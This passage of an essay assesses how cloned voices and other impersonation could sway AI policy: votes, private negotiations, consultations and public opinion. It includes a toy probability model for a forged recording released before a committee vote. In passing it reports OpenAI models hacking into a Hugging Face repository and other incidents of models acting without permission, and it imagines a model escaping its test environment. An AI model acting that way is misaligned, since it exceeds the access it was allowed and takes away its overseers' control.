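The committee's vote is weak evidence that the clone persuaded anybody. LegiScan's *GA HB986* (2024) records that the state's House of Representatives had already passed the bill by 148 to 22. Even if the demonstration won over three of the eight supporters, the committee would have approved the bill without it. The full Senate then tabled the bill on 26 March, two days before the session ended, so the clone did not help produce a law.

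### A real call and an obvious joke

On 14 September 2026, President Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. Thousands of people heard Trump dismiss fears about AI safety for about five minutes, according to International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk to Call AI Safety Fears* (2026). "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, though he added that "we have to be a little bit careful". He was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies should slow the development of their most powerful models.

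The call was genuine, but most of the audience had only a voice to judge by, and a phone speaker in a large hall would hide many of a clone's flaws. Trump's other statements were better evidence. *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026) describes a series of posts in which he wrote much the same thing that day, after similar remarks in Ireland the day before. If an impostor had phoned Huang and called for strict regulation, the posts would have contradicted the call almost at once. An impostor would do better with a subject the president had not discussed, such as one clause of a technical bill.

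That November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, shared an AI-generated clip of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Instagram. The clip advertised Meta's AI agent, Muse. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026) describes Altman in a furry hooded suit and face paint, on a video call with Wang, Mark Zuckerberg and Muse's mascot. It is unclear whether anyone cloned Altman's voice. The costume made the joke obvious, and no policy decision was at stake, so the clip belongs with the satire of the Los Angeles mayoral race rather than with the attacks.

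### Two deceptions that needed no voice

In July 2025, trade groups, law firms and US government agencies received emails that appeared to come from Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China. The emails asked for comments on proposed sanctions against China and came with an attachment that looked like draft legislation. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that opening the attachment would have installed malicious software, which analysts traced to a hacking group linked to Chinese intelligence. The committee's staff discovered the scheme when recipients contacted them with puzzling questions. It is not publicly known whether the hackers got into anybody's files.

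The same pretext would work in AI policy almost unchanged. Committees routinely ask companies and researchers to comment on drafts, and a company that replies may explain which provisions it could accept. The senders did not need a cloned voice, but a voicemail in the chairman's voice telling people to expect the draft might have persuaded more of them to open it.

The second, much larger precedent is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 public consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry generated about 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student who supported the rules submitted another 7.7 million under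 invented names.

That December, the commission voted three to two to repeal the rules. There is little reason to think that the fake comments changed the outcome, because the members split along party lines and the commission said it had not relied on the many near-identical comments that simply took a side. But the attorney general did not publish these findings until May 2021, more than three years after the vote.

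### Private talks between officials and companies

Few people take part in private negotiations over AI rules, and outsiders seldom know what is said. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and warned that the industry might end up policing itself. An impostor using a clone of a chief executive's voice could ring a negotiator and say that the company would accept a disputed clause. The negotiator could not check this against public statements, because companies do not publish the concessions they are prepared to make.

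An urgent incident would make a cloned-voice call easier to believe. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked into a repository at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Rogue AI Hack Urgently Needs Federal Investigation, AI Safety Researchers Warn* that AI safety and policy researchers then asked the Trump administration to investigate. In the first hours after such an incident, an official would expect unusual calls from the laboratory and would not be surprised by a request for discretion.

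Fraudsters already use requests for secrecy to discourage victims from checking, as with the non-disclosure agreement in the Singapore fraud. Shelton's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* describes charges that American prosecutors brought in November 2026 against three men accused of stealing more than $129 million from companies. The men allegedly began by asking an employee for help with a "confidential financial transaction", and used AI-generated voices and images of executives and lawyers to support the request. The same approach could work on an official who believes that a laboratory is sharing an unpublished security flaw.

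Repeated contact is the best protection. After the Rubio impersonation, Senator James Risch told the news outlet NOTUS that he sometimes spoke to Rubio several times a day and always asked, "Is this really you, Marco?" He doubted that anyone would try to impersonate Rubio to him, because he knew Rubio too well. Risch had also received a call from someone who said that the Speaker of the House wanted to talk to him. He was suspicious and called John Thune, the Senate majority leader, who told him that other people had been getting such calls.

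Most legislators probably know the heads of AI companies far less well than Risch knows Rubio, so they have fewer private details to test a caller with. But their staff deal regularly with the companies' lobbyists and exchange drafts with them in writing. Staff would discover a false concession when the real lobbyist next objected to the clause, so an impostor would find it easier to learn a negotiating position than to change the text of a bill. Private talks seem the most exposed of the four ways to influence AI policy considered here.

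### Legislative votes

A vote is a chokepoint of the kind Chesney and Citron describe, and one or two members sometimes decide it. It is normal for a party leader to call a wavering member the night before, so the member would have no reason to find such a call odd.

However, many votes on AI bills are not close. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously by voice vote, as the Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* reports, and the Georgia bill passed the House with 126 votes to spare. One recording would not have reversed either result. Members also vote on a written text, and party managers who have counted the votes beforehand would ask any member who changed sides why.

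The US Senate passes some bills by unanimous consent, so a single objection stops them, as Ted Cruz's did in September. An impostor would have to fool only one senator to block such a bill. But the senator would have to object in public, so the impersonated leader would hear about it quickly and could correct the mistake at the next attempt to pass the bill.

A bill postponed near the end of a legislative session may not come up again. The Georgia Senate, for example, never returned to Thomas's bill after tabling it. A forger could therefore defeat a bill at that stage without changing anyone's opinion of it, because a disturbing recording may be enough to postpone the vote.

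### Public consultations

Cloned voices add the least risk to public consultations, where most people respond in writing. Anyone who wants to submit millions of comments can use text, and a language model can now word each one differently, which would make them harder to filter out than those of 2017. A flood of calls to legislators' offices in many invented voices would be a similar problem, but those voices would not be clones because they would not imitate particular people.

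An impostor could achieve more with one cloned voice by posing as a known researcher at a hearing that takes evidence by telephone. The agency could judge an argument on its merits whoever made it, but the value of a claim to have seen a laboratory's unpublished test results would depend entirely on the witness. Hearings usually leave a public record, though, so the real researcher or a colleague would have a good chance of finding the testimony and disowning it before the agency decided.

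### Public opinion

A forgery aimed at the public can reach millions of people without getting past anyone's staff. Sky TG24 reported in *'Sam Altman è morto', fake news Wikipedia finisce nella ricerca Google* (2026) that in August 2026 somebody changed Altman's Wikipedia page to say that he had died in Seattle, apparently murdered, and that Google's search results repeated the claim. The edit lasted less than an hour, but Antipov (2026) explains in *Смерть, которой не было* that Google's search engine was already presenting it as fact. The hoax did not need a cloned voice, and Altman could easily disprove it because he was alive. He would find it much harder to disprove a fake recording of a private remark.

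Recent events have also given people reasons to believe damaging claims about AI companies. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing doubts about OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack. In October Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents in which its models had acted without permission, though none as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026). A recording of a cloned voice admitting to another incident would fit what many people already suspect. Simon, Altay and Mercier could fairly reply that such a recording would mostly convince people who already distrusted the company, and so would change few opinions.

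Public opinion is also slow to affect AI law, and the head of a large company can reach as many people with a denial as the forger did with the fake. A single false clip is therefore unlikely to change policy through public opinion, unless it appears just before a decision.

Attacks that fail can still influence policy, because legislators use them as arguments. When NOTUS asked senators about the Rubio impostor, Ron Wyden mentioned his Algorithmic Accountability Act, and Josh Hawley called for labels on AI content and a legal right to one's own name and image. Hawley's proposals concern impersonation, but Wyden's bill is mainly about companies assessing the automated systems they use for important decisions, and would have done little to stop a false voicemail. The Biden robocall may have affected policy more directly, by influencing the federal ruling on AI voices in calls. So far, cloned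 voices have affected AI governance more clearly as a subject for legislation than as a means of deceiving legislators.

### A forged confession the night before a vote

Suppose a legislative committee will vote at ten in the morning on a bill requiring AI laboratories to report safety incidents, and the bill looks likely to fail. At nine the evening before, someone who wants it to pass uses an anonymous account to post a forged 40-second recording. In it, a laboratory chief seems to tell a colleague that a model escaped from its test environment in the spring and that the company kept it quiet.

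Let *t* be the chance that the undecided members hear the recording before they vote and before they hear a convincing rebuttal. Let *b* be the chance that they believe it if they do, and *d* the chance that their belief changes the result. The forgery then changes the vote with probability

*P* = *t* × *b* × *d*.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Thirteen hours is long enough for a clip to spread, but the company will deny it and some staff will advise members to ignore it, so let *t* be 60%. Let *b* be 30%. Suppose a member already thought it 30% likely that the company was hiding an incident. If the member thinks a genuine leak if the company is hiding an incident is as likely as a forgery if it isn't, the recording should leave that estimate at 30%. If the member thinks the leak is three times as likely, the estimate should rise to 56%.

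The value of *d* depends on the margin. Suppose five undecided members believe the recording, and each then has an independent 10% chance of switching to support the bill. If the bill needs one more vote, the chance of getting it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If it needs three, the chance is 0.9%. If one bill in ten needs one more vote and the rest need three, *d* averages about 5%.

With these values, *P* is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.9%. The table shows how *P* changes when one assumption changes and the other two stay the same.

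| Assumption | Low value | High value | *P* at the low value | *P* at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time (*t*) | 30% | 90% | 0.45% | 1.35% |
| Is believed (*b*) | 10% | 60% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Is decisive (*d*) | 0.9% | 41% | 0.16% | 7.4% |

The most important assumption is whether the recording would be decisive. Doubling any of the three factors doubles the result, but this one has the widest plausible range. Its high value is about 46 times its low value, compared with three times for timing and six times for belief. A better clone would raise only *b*, and even a perfect one could not make a lopsided vote close.

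The average of 5% is misleading if the forger can choose the occasion. If the forger waits for a vote that depends on one member, *d* is 41%, and with the high values for timing and belief as well, *P* reaches 22%. With the low values for all three, *P* is about 0.03%. That range is far too wide to be a forecast, but it suggests that legislatures should be most careful with unverified recordings when the count is known to be close.

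The calculation also assumes that members decide independently, but in practice they hear the same recording and talk to one another. If there is a 10% chance that all five switch and otherwise none do, *d* is 10% whether the bill needs one vote or three. This would make the closest votes safer than the table suggests and the less close ones more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out postponements, which in the last days of a session could defeat a bill that was about to pass.

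### If the recording is real

Now suppose the laboratory chief really said it, and the company claims the recording is AI-generated. Phoning the company would not settle whether the recording is real, as in the earlier example of the secretly recorded minister. In experiments, false denials helped politicians keep support, and they might help a company too.

Suppose the undecided members would have had a 60% chance of believing the recording if nobody had heard of voice cloning, but now have a 30% chance. With the earlier values for timing and decisiveness, this extra doubt has a 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.05 = 0.9% chance of changing the vote. This matches the earlier result only because of the numbers chosen, but public warnings about fakes create the same trade-off.

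Whether a committee should ignore every recording it cannot verify depends on what share of them are genuine and on which mistake does more harm. If dismissing a real confession is three times as harmful as believing a false one, ignoring them all is better than believing them all only when fewer than a quarter are genuine.

Dismissing a true warning may well be a worse mistake than acting on a forged one. Investigators may expose a forgery within days, and the legislature can then amend any law based on it, whereas dismissing a true warning leaves a dangerous fault in place and discourages the next employee from speaking. The opposing argument is that laws are hard to repeal, and that one exposed forgery would give companies an excuse to reject true reports for years. That excuse would hurt the people who want stricter rules, even if one of their own supporters had made the fake.

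Courts face a similar choice. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for American courts. Judges are considering changes to the rules of evidence, according to the article, although few cases have come up so far. The warning may be correct, but it would also be convenient for an AI company whose own chief executive was on a disputed recording.

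A legislature can ask for evidence that does not depend on the voice. A hidden escape from a test environment should have left logs, messages between engineers and a record of which model was running. The committee can demand these, protect employees who come forward, and question the chief under oath, which makes a false denial a crime. A forger who knew little about the laboratory would probably get some details wrong. None of this can happen overnight, so the committee has to postpone the vote or decide on the evidence it had before the recording appeared. The bill would make the next recording easier to check, because a laboratory that must report its incidents must also keep records of them.
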